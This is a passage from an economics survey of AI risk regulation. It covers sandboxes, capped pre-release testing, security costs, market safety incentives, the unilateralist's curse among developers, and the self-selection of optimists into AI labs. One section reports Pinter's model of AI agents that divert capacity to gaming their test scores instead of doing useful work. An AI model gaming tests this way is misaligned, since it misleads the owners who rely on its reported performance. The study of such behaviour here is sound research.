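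They therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets firms in low-damage sectors choose freely and bans the technology in high-damage sectors until a set date. In their model, some version of this always improves on doing nothing, and combining it with a tax works better still. The government only has to identify which sectors are above the damage threshold, not measure the damage in each one precisely. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies stricter rules to high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

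### Testing a product before releasing it

A government could also learn about a product by letting a limited number of people try it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that can release an AI product to everyone at once or test it on a sample of users first. A larger sample is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it exposes the public to more harm. After the test, the developer can release the product widely or withdraw it.

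The developer collects the full value of the product to its users but suffers, at most, the harm that a single household would. It is also more optimistic than the regulator. It therefore tests on too many people and releases some products that the planner would withdraw.

Suppose a product is worth $10 billion to its users, and the regulator expects it to do $15 billion of harm to the public. If the developer agreed with that estimate and had to pay for the harm afterward, it would not release the product. But if it expected only $5 billion of harm, the threat of damages would not stop the release, even though the developer could afford to pay them.

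An advance tax avoids this, because the regulator can base it on its own estimate. A $15 billion tax would stop the release whatever the developer believed. The tax is less reliable before the test, because an optimistic developer expects the test to go well and so wants a bigger test. In one version of the model, the chance of learning anything rises with the square root of the number of testers. In that version, a developer that expects twice as much from the test as the regulator does wants four times as many testers, even if it pays for all the harm the regulator expects during the test.

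The regulator could in theory adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but it can't observe those beliefs, and a developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A flat tax per user gets the size of the test right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that the regulator limit the number of testers, then approve or ban the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, since every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows. The rule also works when the developer can't pay for all the harm.

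Its advantage in the paper is only over a tax at a constant rate, and only before the test. After the test, a tax does just as well, because the regulator can set it at zero for a good product and at the whole price for a bad one. Before the test, a tax that jumped sharply when the developer exceeded the right number of testers would also work.

The proposal also assumes that the regulator's estimate of the harm is correct. If the developer's optimism is justified, the rule blocks good products. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that damages work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risks. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability often does better than advance restrictions when society chooses between two competing technologies.

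Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their recommendation since they first circulated the paper in 2023. In an early version, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and favored combining mandatory testing with liability. By March 2025, they had replaced this with the two-stage rule that appears in the 2026 revision. So the case for approval over liability seems to depend heavily on how the model treats disagreement about the risks.

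A test also has to be safe enough to run. In this model, a test has no value if early harm can't be undone, and the regulator should allow or forbid the product based on what it already expects. A test of a possibly catastrophic AI could cause the catastrophe, or it could fail to reveal a danger that appears only in wide use.

Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Anthropic voluntarily limited a release in April 2026. Its Project Glasswing gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos, partly to learn about the risks before a wider release. In their economic model, a developer would do this only if its own expected share of the harm exceeded the price it could charge. Real developers may have stronger reasons to test, such as concern for their reputation or fear of regulation.

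### Losses that adopters bear themselves

A company has good reason to be careful about accidents that hurt its own business. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that can lose money when hackers break into its AI systems. More capable AI is more productive, but the company gets the most from it by giving it access to more data and more authority to act, which makes a break-in more damaging.

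If θ is the AI's capability, α is how widely the company uses it, and s is spending on security, profit is

(θ + µ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + s)] × λαθ − s

Here µ measures how well the company has organized its work to benefit from AI, and λ now measures how costly a break-in is. The first two terms are the net productivity gain. The third is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the loss, and the last is security spending.

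When break-ins are costly enough to justify some security spending, the best level of AI use is θ + µ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where θ is the AI's capability. With µ and λ both at 4, the company uses 2 units of AI when capability is 1, but only 1 unit when capability is 4. At a capability of 9, the productivity gains are large enough to bring use back up to 2. So a company that pays for its own losses may use less AI as the AI becomes more capable.

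The company still ignores losses to others, such as customers whose data the hackers steal. If other people lose a quarter as much as the company does in a break-in, the best level of use at a capability of 4 falls from 1 to about 0.06. The result also depends on AI getting more access as it improves. A company that gave each system only the access it needed could use better AI more widely without increasing the damage from a break-in.

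### Competition among business customers

Competition can make companies spend more on safety when accidents drive customers away. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers several firms that build products on one provider's language model, such as competing travel agencies that use it to run their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency suffers, not the provider. Both can pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

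A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from its rivals. The agencies would make more money together if they all spent less on safety, but none of them wants to fall behind. Suppose five agencies offer very similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, they use 91 percent more safety data than would maximize the industry's profits. They even use 9 percent more than would maximize profits and customers' benefits combined, though that measure leaves out the harm accidents do to customers.

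Competition among firms that adopt AI rewards safety, because a careless firm that has an accident loses money and its careful rivals don't. This differs from the developers' race, where competition rewards companies that cut safety to go faster.

More competitors don't necessarily mean more safety, however. With five agencies instead of two, each sells less and earns less from preventing accidents. In the same example, each agency would use about 20 percent less safety data.

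The provider may also spend too little on safety. Safety training on the shared model helps every agency, but the provider has to bargain with each of them over fees and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it can capture half the gain through flat subscription fees, and the benefit to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount of training data. If the agencies also do their own training, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. Minimum safety standards can raise the total amount of training, but if they are too strict, the agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

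Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the mechanism probably wouldn't extend to them. An agency pays for a safer chatbot because it may win customers from its rivals by doing so. A catastrophe would hit careful and careless agencies alike, so preventing one wouldn't help an agency win business. Customers also notice bad legal advice soon after they get it, but they can't see when a product has slightly lowered the chance of a disaster.

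### Prices and AI agents that pursue their own goals

Markets might also restrain the AI systems themselves. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements considers firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, programs that decide how to do a task. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and work the owner doesn't want. For instance, a coding agent might use its capacity to pass the tests that measure its performance instead of writing software that works.

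The agent cares about the firm's profit and about its test score, and it balances the two:

m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The right side is the agent's gain in score from diverting one more unit, which falls as the amount already diverted, b, rises. The weight on the score is ψ, and b₀ sets how quickly the gain falls. On the left, m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a shared disaster.

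If all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. With cheaper labor, each remaining unit of useful AI earns more profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline. It works only because the agents care somewhat about profit, and it comes at the workers' expense.

But diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. That risk lowers the profits people can expect to keep without reducing the agents' test scores, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agents. When they expect a disaster, they divert more, which makes one more likely.

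This feedback can give the same economy two very different outcomes. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster destroys 99 percent of output. In the good outcome, agents divert 3 percent of capacity and the chance of disaster is 14 percent. In the bad one, they divert 87 percent and disaster is almost certain. Useful work has become so scarce that one more unit is worth five times as much as in the good outcome. But people can expect to keep only about 2 percent of profits, compared with 86 percent, and this drop overwhelms the effect of prices. (There is also an outcome with 35 percent diversion, but it is unstable.)

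Pinter asked four language models to estimate realistic values and collected 12 sets of answers. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, with a chance of disaster between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. The feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The answers also included more pessimistic scenarios, two of which imply disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. All of these figures rest on language models' guesses, and nobody yet has good data on how much capacity real agents divert.

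### Too much AI in one sector, too little in another

Pinter then lets owners decide how much AI capacity to install. Three terms separate the benefit to society of another unit of capacity from the benefit to its owner, who ignores what happens when all owners expand together:

- The price term comes from wages. Expansion by all firms raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The higher wages themselves only move money from owners to workers.
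- The incentive term comes from agents' response to risk. More diversion makes a disaster likelier, so agents do even less useful work.
- The direct-risk term is the greater chance that everyone loses part of their income.

With one sector, the price term and both risk terms are negative if agents divert some capacity and the feedback isn't too strong. In Pinter's example, owners install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best. At 1 unit, the last bit of capacity costs 0.200 but is worth only 0.141 to society. If firms had to hire their workers before the agents divided up their capacity, the price term would disappear, but the two risk terms would still make investment too high.

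Shifting some of that investment into checking what the agents do would also help. But if firms keep the same AI capacity, more checking isn't always an improvement. When all firms check more, useful work expands and wages rise, which cancels part of the benefit. If there were no shared risk, owners would check slightly too much.

With two sectors, owners can install too little AI. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices, and people need both. More AI in the device industry makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce. This raises the price of software, so the software agents return to useful work because it pays better. The device companies don't receive the value of that work, so they have too little reason to install more AI.

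In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 percent. Each extra unit of software capacity adds 0.63 units of diversion, but each extra unit of device capacity removes 0.02. Welfare would rise with slightly less AI in software or slightly more in devices.

A charge on AI capacity can therefore do harm if it falls on the wrong sector. For a very small charge, the changes per unit of charge are:

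| Charge on | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

The gains are small. A charge on both sectors equal to 10 percent of the average cost of installing more capacity would be worth about as much as a 0.047 percent rise in consumption.

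About 94 percent of the welfare gain from more AI in devices comes from the price term, meaning the extra useful work in software, and little comes from preventing disasters. The gain depends on people needing both products. If they could easily replace software with devices, the price of software would rise less, and the gain would disappear.

Pinter varied the agents' incentives in 27 ways. More AI in devices raised welfare in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14. A small charge on both sectors raised welfare in all 27. In this model, then, a government that can't tell which sector is which would do better to charge both than to guess which one to charge.

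## The unilateralist's curse: when the most optimistic developer decides for all

In most of the models so far, a company takes excessive risk because of something it gains or a loss it doesn't bear. But developers who care only about the common good can also take too much risk if any one of them can act without the others' agreement. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

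Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the rabbits to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several parties share a goal, each judges separately whether an action would serve it, and any one of them can take the action for everybody. The party with the most favorable opinion therefore decides. If the action is harmful, that party has overestimated its value the most.

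### Five well-meaning developers

In the model, an action has a true value V, which may be negative. Each of N parties sees only an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A party acts wrongly only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five parties, the chance that all of them avoid this mistake is 0.84^5, or 42 percent, so the harmful action goes ahead 58 percent of the time. With three parties the figure is 40 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. None of the parties is biased, since each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

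The same numbers can describe a launch decision. Suppose five developers would all accept a risk of extinction of up to 4.9 percent, as Jones's planner would at γ = 2, and the true risk is 10 percent. If their estimates of the odds are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.2, each has a 16 percent chance of putting the risk below 4.9 percent. At least one of the five would then launch 58 percent of the time. If the true risk were 20 percent, the chance of a launch would fall to about 10 percent, because a developer would have to underestimate the risk by much more to find it acceptable. The curse is therefore worst for actions that are only moderately bad compared with how widely estimates vary.

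The parties can correct for this by being more cautious. If each of the five acts only when its estimate exceeds about +0.8, the chance that at least one takes a harmful action with a true value of −1 returns to 16 percent. With the same threshold, at least one still takes a good action with a true value of +1 99 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a single party that acts on any positive estimate.

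The best threshold depends on which values were plausible to begin with. For true values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. A party with an estimate of 0.54 would expect a true value of 0.27 if it knew nothing about the other party, because half of a high estimate is probably error. But its decision matters only if the other party holds back, which suggests that the other party's estimate was lower. Taking that into account lowers the expected value to zero.

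### Why liability and prize-sharing don't cure it

A developer with a small stake in the losses accepts more risk than the planner even when they agree on how large the risk is. Under the curse, all developers share the planner's cutoff for acceptable risk but disagree about how large the risk is. Making developers pay damages would close the gap caused by unequal stakes but do little about the curse because, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, damages don't stop a developer that expects little harm.

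The curse can also arise without a race. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a party that favors the action is just as happy if someone else takes it. Sharing the prize equally would therefore slow a race without reducing the curse. Perfect information about the danger would reduce the curse but not slow a race.

Tan uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for the extra reason a developer has to deploy first when it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan calls this reason the "saviour premium" and thinks that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all used it to justify their companies' haste. The motive may be unselfish, but this is still a race, because each developer cares which of them deploys. Developers who agreed about the average danger could still race if each trusted only itself.

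The unilateralist's curse is most similar to the winner's curse in auctions. If twenty companies bid for the same drilling rights, the one that most overestimates the oil will tend to win and pay too much. The standard defense is to bid less than one's estimate, just as the five parties should act only on estimates above +0.8. But people don't always do this. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports data from experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. In the version meant to produce the winner's curse, people bid 3.78 on average, while fully rational bidders would have bid about 3.00. In a version where the same mistake in reasoning leads people to bid too little, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00.

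An auction winner who overpays loses its own money, whereas a developer that wrongly launches a dangerous system harms everyone. The auction winner can also learn to bid lower next time, but nobody can apply the lesson of a launch that ends in catastrophe.

### Sharing estimates, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which tells parties in this situation to become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to do it. With five parties and the same errors as before, the model gives these results:

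| Rule | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Helpful action (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each acts only above about +0.8 | 16% | 99% |
| One party decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act if the average estimate is positive | 1% | 99% |

Pooling the estimates works best because the errors mostly cancel, but it also requires the most from the parties, who have to know who the others are and report honestly. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists are deciding whether to publish a recipe for a virus. People may also still disagree after seeing the same evidence. AI companies would have the further problem of telling competitors what their unreleased models can do. They could compare estimates of danger at the regular meetings that companies promised in the White House accord, if they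 were willing.

A vote requires less, since the parties don't have to share their reasons or change their opinions. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". If a vote is impossible, a party can imagine one and act only if it thinks most of the others would approve. A group could also let its tallest member decide, which would remove the curse but would not protect against that person's mistakes.

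American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who should vote is harder. If only parties able to take the action can vote, the result leans toward acting, because some who thought it was a bad idea never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier AI developers would leave out every company and scientist who decided that nobody should build such systems, as well as the billions of people who would bear the consequences. On the other hand, Bostrom and colleagues suggest it may be unfair to give a vote to a party that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

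### What rational parties and real people do

The basic model assumes that each party acts on its own estimate without considering why the others haven't acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a formal reply posted online, applies a 1998 analysis of jury voting by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to show that fully rational parties would consider it. Suppose 15 scientists each decide whether to write a paper that may be dangerous. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, both kinds of mistake are equally costly, and each scientist's private impression is right 75 percent of the time. If the paper is harmful and all of them follow their impressions, at least one will write it 99 percent of the time.

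For a scientist with a favorable impression, writing the paper matters only if the other 14 stay silent. If those 14 are following their impressions, their silence means they all think the paper is harmful, so the scientist should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent regardless, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and each scientist should go back to trusting their own impression. The stable outcome is for each scientist with a favorable impression to choose at random, writing the paper about 15 percent of the time.

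Under that strategy, a harmful paper appears about 43 percent of the time, and a good paper fails to appear about 18 percent of the time. Adding more scientists hardly changes these figures, so the chance of a harmful paper appearing no longer approaches 100 percent as the group grows. Even so, scientists who act rationally but don't confer do much worse than they would with a majority vote, which would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

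Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people actually behave in *It Only Takes One*. They ran eight main experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with AI researchers, elected policymakers and doctors. People usually acted too readily, going ahead when the action looked only slightly better than the alternative even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which held some of them back. This reluctance reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

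One of the experiments was a game with two boxes, one of which held a reward. The group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B, and each member had a private clue of known reliability. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, built a simulation from approximations of the experiment's data. In groups of three playing for one cent, people insisted on box B only if their clue was at least about 76 percent reliable, and the best threshold was about 75 percent. In groups of 40, the best threshold rose to about 96 percent, but people's threshold barely moved, to about 77 percent. With a reward of one dollar, people's thresholds were about 4 points higher, so the groups of three were slightly too cautious.

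These results are mildly encouraging for frontier AI, where only a few companies can take some of the most dangerous steps and their leaders know what is at stake. But a dollar is very little, and the players had nothing to gain privately from choosing box B. A founder who stood to become rich and famous might mind the responsibility less.

### How well the model fits AI developers

AI developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and use similar methods, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation between any two parties' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five acts wrongly falls from 58 to 41 percent. If they all made exactly the same error, it would be 16 percent, as if there were only one of them. But correlation also weakens the remedies. At 0.5, a majority vote would approve the harmful action 11 percent of the time instead of 3 percent,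 and averaging the estimates would do so 10 percent of the time instead of 1. A vote among companies that share a blind spot mostly confirms it. (The model also assumes that the group's estimates are right on average, which would fail if optimists were more likely to become developers in the first place.)

The number of parties depends on the action. Few companies can train a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many more can act once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone with suitable computers can then run or modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best models with public weights only several months behind the leading private ones. R Street's *Model Panic*, a think tank's commentary, describes the Chinese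 model GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, as within one percentage point of leading American models. So three careful companies may keep a dangerous capability to themselves, but not for long. In the example, going from three parties to ten doubles the chance of a harmful action.

A developer should treat its rivals' restraint as evidence of danger only if they could have acted and chose not to because of the risk. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A rival couldn't infer from the shutdown that Anthropic had changed its mind about the models' safety.

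If a developer voluntarily held back a model, that would be strong evidence that it thought the model was unsafe, because delay is so expensive. According to an argument posted by Willison (2026), developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money. For the same reason, a rival's decision to release is weak evidence that the rival thinks the model is safe.

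The Anthropic case also shows that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse is milder for actions that someone can undo, though the group may still waste effort reversing mistakes, and some harm may happen before anyone notices. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that there is no way to recall every copy of published weights once people have downloaded them.

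The curse also worsens over time when an action is irreversible, because the parties must keep deciding to wait. If five parties reconsider a year later and their errors are independent of the first year's, the chance that at least one has acted rises from 58 to 82 percent, the same as for ten parties deciding once. In reality, people's opinions persist from year to year, so the increase would be smaller.

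### From GPT-2 to open-weight models

In an early AI example, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and released smaller ones in stages. Outsiders made at least two attempts to reproduce it. One replicator explained in *Addendum* that he had decided not to release the result, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a more powerful model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their copy so that others could build on it (*OpenGPT-2*). When OpenAI released the full model, it remarked that larger language models had appeared since August. One replicator's restraint couldn't keep a model like GPT-2 private once another had published. Few people would now call GPT-2 dangerous, though, so the Brown researchers' judgment may well have been correct.

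The episode also shows a limitation of the model, which gives an action one fixed value. The effect of releasing an AI model depends on what other people have already released or soon will. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calculates this effect separately for attackers and defenders. In the baseline, a sophisticated attacker denied access to a model takes 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and an ordinary defender takes 1.43 years. After one year, the attacker has a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and the defender has a 50 percent chance. An immediate release would therefore raise the attacker's chance of access at that date by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50.

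This doesn't settle the matter in favor of release. Less skilled attackers would find few substitutes on their own, so a release gives them almost the whole benefit, and nobody can undo it. Commey's rates are also assumptions, not measurements. But they show what developers who disagree about a release could compare, such as how soon attackers would get something similar anyway. Such evidence might narrow their disagreement more than debating whether openness is good.

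### Mavericks and vetoes

A common objection is that people who act alone have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, among others, and argues that society already punishes dissent so heavily that another rule favoring conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues presumably thought it wrong, and reply that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference.

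Some of the examples don't fit the model, which assumes that people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Harriet Tubman and the slaveholders she defied didn't share a goal. A commenter on the essay makes the same point about Ellsberg, since many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often make individual caution unnecessary. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because years of trials will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where the chance of disaster is small, the field is poorly regulated and the technology is new, and he says future AI meets all three conditions. Governments have since begun to intervene, for example through export controls on Anthropic's models, but AI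 still has nothing like the sequence of trials a drug must pass. Developers also lose by waiting, which pushes them to act and so worsens the curse, whereas deference would have offset it.

A rule that requires everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party then decides. If each of five parties can block an action with a true value of +1, at least one will block it 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. In AI, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that speculative fears are keeping the best models behind paywalls. But one company's refusal to publish its weights doesn't stop another from publishing, so it isn't a veto in the model's sense.

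Control over chips could create a real veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that would run only under rules signed by several approvers, such as major states. Any approver could then halt the whole industry. The paper suggests that this might be desirable for research on more advanced AI, given the danger to everyone, with a basic set of rules allowing existing systems to keep running. It also considers requiring only some approvers to agree.

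With five approvers and the same errors as before, requiring all five signatures would give the good action a 42 percent chance of approval and the harmful one a 0.01 percent chance. Requiring four would raise those chances to 82 and 0.3 percent, and requiring three would raise them to 97 and 3 percent. If the harmful action might cause extinction and the good one could be proposed again next year, requiring four signatures rather than three would probably be worth the delay.

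## Whether optimists select themselves into frontier AI

The unilateralist's curse can affect developers even when their estimates of the danger are right on average. It gets worse if people who think AI is safe are more likely to become developers. Suppose the five developers in the example of a harmful action all come from the more optimistic half of equally informed people. Each one's chance of wrongly acting doubles from 16 to 32 percent, and the chance that at least one acts rises from 58 to 85 percent. A majority vote would approve the action 19 percent of the time instead of 3 percent.

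This selection could happen when people found or join a company, when investors fund it, or when worried employees leave. Whether it has happened in AI depends partly on what the developers are optimistic about.

### Risk, benefits and one's own company

An optimistic developer that means to stop at a 4.9 percent risk of catastrophe, the cutoff of Jones's planner at γ = 2, will accept a true risk of 9.3 percent if it underestimates the odds by half. This error multiplies the effect of a small stake in the losses, so it would raise the $1 trillion company's cutoff from 75 to 86 percent. For optimism alone to raise the cutoff from 4.9 to 75 percent, as the small stake does, a developer would have to underestimate the odds by a factor of 58. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would be that wrong only if the true risk were 87 percent.

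Optimism about the benefits, by contrast, can lead someone to go ahead with AI even if they rate the danger as high, as Jones's planner does when AI halves mortality.

A founder can also be pessimistic about AI in general but think their own company would build it more safely than a rival. Suppose a founder believes that rivals' AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and their own only 10 percent. If the new company has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, entering the race lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that adds more than 2.5 points to the risk of every project, the founder has made the world less safe, even if their company is the most careful one.

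### Who enters

The classic evidence on overconfident entry comes from *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999). They had groups of students decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight winners. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With room for four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group, and ten would lose $10 overall.

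In some rounds chance determined the ranking, and in others skill at puzzles or trivia did. More students entered when skill counted. This difference was largest among students who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, and as a group those entrants tended to lose money. They anticipated the crowding and expected the average entrant to lose, but they expected to profit themselves. They seem to have overlooked that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason.

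AI companies may be making a similar mistake about safety. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. Unlike the trivia players, who found out their scores, a company may get no clear feedback about its relative safety until something goes badly wrong.

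Entry into frontier AI probably also selects for people who take the danger seriously. Someone who thinks AI will never be very capable has little reason to join a frontier lab or to fear one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity about five times higher in a world of rapid AI progress than in one of slow progress. So a company that hires people who expect rapid progress may end up with higher risk estimates than a university department.

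A single estimate of overall risk can hide this optimism. Suppose an AI engineer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, and a 12 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. A skeptical professor puts the same chances at 20 and 50 percent. Both would tell a survey that the risk is about 10 percent. But a developer who has already built such a system needs only the second probability to decide whether to launch it, and the engineer's estimate of that probability is far more optimistic.

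### Who gets funded

Edward Miller's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) explains why optimistic investors have more influence on share prices than pessimistic ones. Pessimists can bet against a share by selling it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If short selling is difficult, all they can do is not own the share, so an investor who thinks it worthless has no more effect on its price than one who thinks it slightly overpriced.

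Suppose 1,000 investors can each buy one share in a company that has issued 100. Their valuations follow a normal distribution with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $20. The 100 most optimistic investors buy the shares, and the price settles near $126. If the standard deviation rises to $40, the price rises to about $151, although the average valuation is still $100. The company can then raise money more cheaply and buy more computing power.

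OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, whose shares are very hard to short, and a bet on extinction would never pay out anyway.

Miller's mechanism favors optimism about profits, though, and only weakly optimism about safety. An investor who expects a successful company to be worth $4 trillion, but sees a 20 percent chance that everyone dies first, values it at $3.2 trillion. That investor will outbid one who sees no danger but expects the company to be worth only $1 trillion. So a developer can raise large sums from investors who are quite worried about the danger it poses.

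### Who leaves and who stays

Several people appear to have left AI developers in 2026 because of their beliefs about AI risk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, writing that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's complaint is about how the company works, and doesn't by itself show whether he estimates the risk to be higher than his former colleagues do.

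Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but stayed. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, which is the opposite of what one would expect if worried people reliably left. But this is only Marks's impression, and senior staff may have joined when the field attracted mostly people who worried about AI. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before people got rich from language models.

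Pay makes worried people slower to leave. Coxon left after four months, and Anthropic's shares vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Someone with several years of valuable shares would give up much more by leaving early, and even someone whose shares have vested gives up future grants. Others stay because they are fatalistic. In a *Time* interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

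The warnings come from several companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that asks the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. Someone who thought the risk was 1 percent could also have signed it. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some of them think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

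*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI leaders' stated fears are not just marketing, partly because those fears are older than their companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in 2017 he described a fear that an arms race would lead developers to neglect safety. This is good evidence against the idea that frontier AI attracts only people who see no danger. It is weaker evidence about the average employee, because the people who speak publicly choose to, and contented staff rarely make the news. Some leaders are also optimists. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

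Low estimates of the general risk can't explain why people like Hubinger and Nanda stay. They may expect large benefits, think the race would go on without them, or trust their own company more than its rivals. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how that trust worked at Anthropic, where Zarkesh had led a research infrastructure team. If the company is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Employees also gain a reason to think badly of competitors, because a kinder view would make Anthropic's own speed harder to defend. Coxon, who hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, likewise spoke of what sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

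These are two former employees' accounts of one company, and Zarkesh gives contrary evidence. Anthropic has delayed its next large training run and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, which a company that cared only about staying ahead would not do.

### What the surveys can and can't compare

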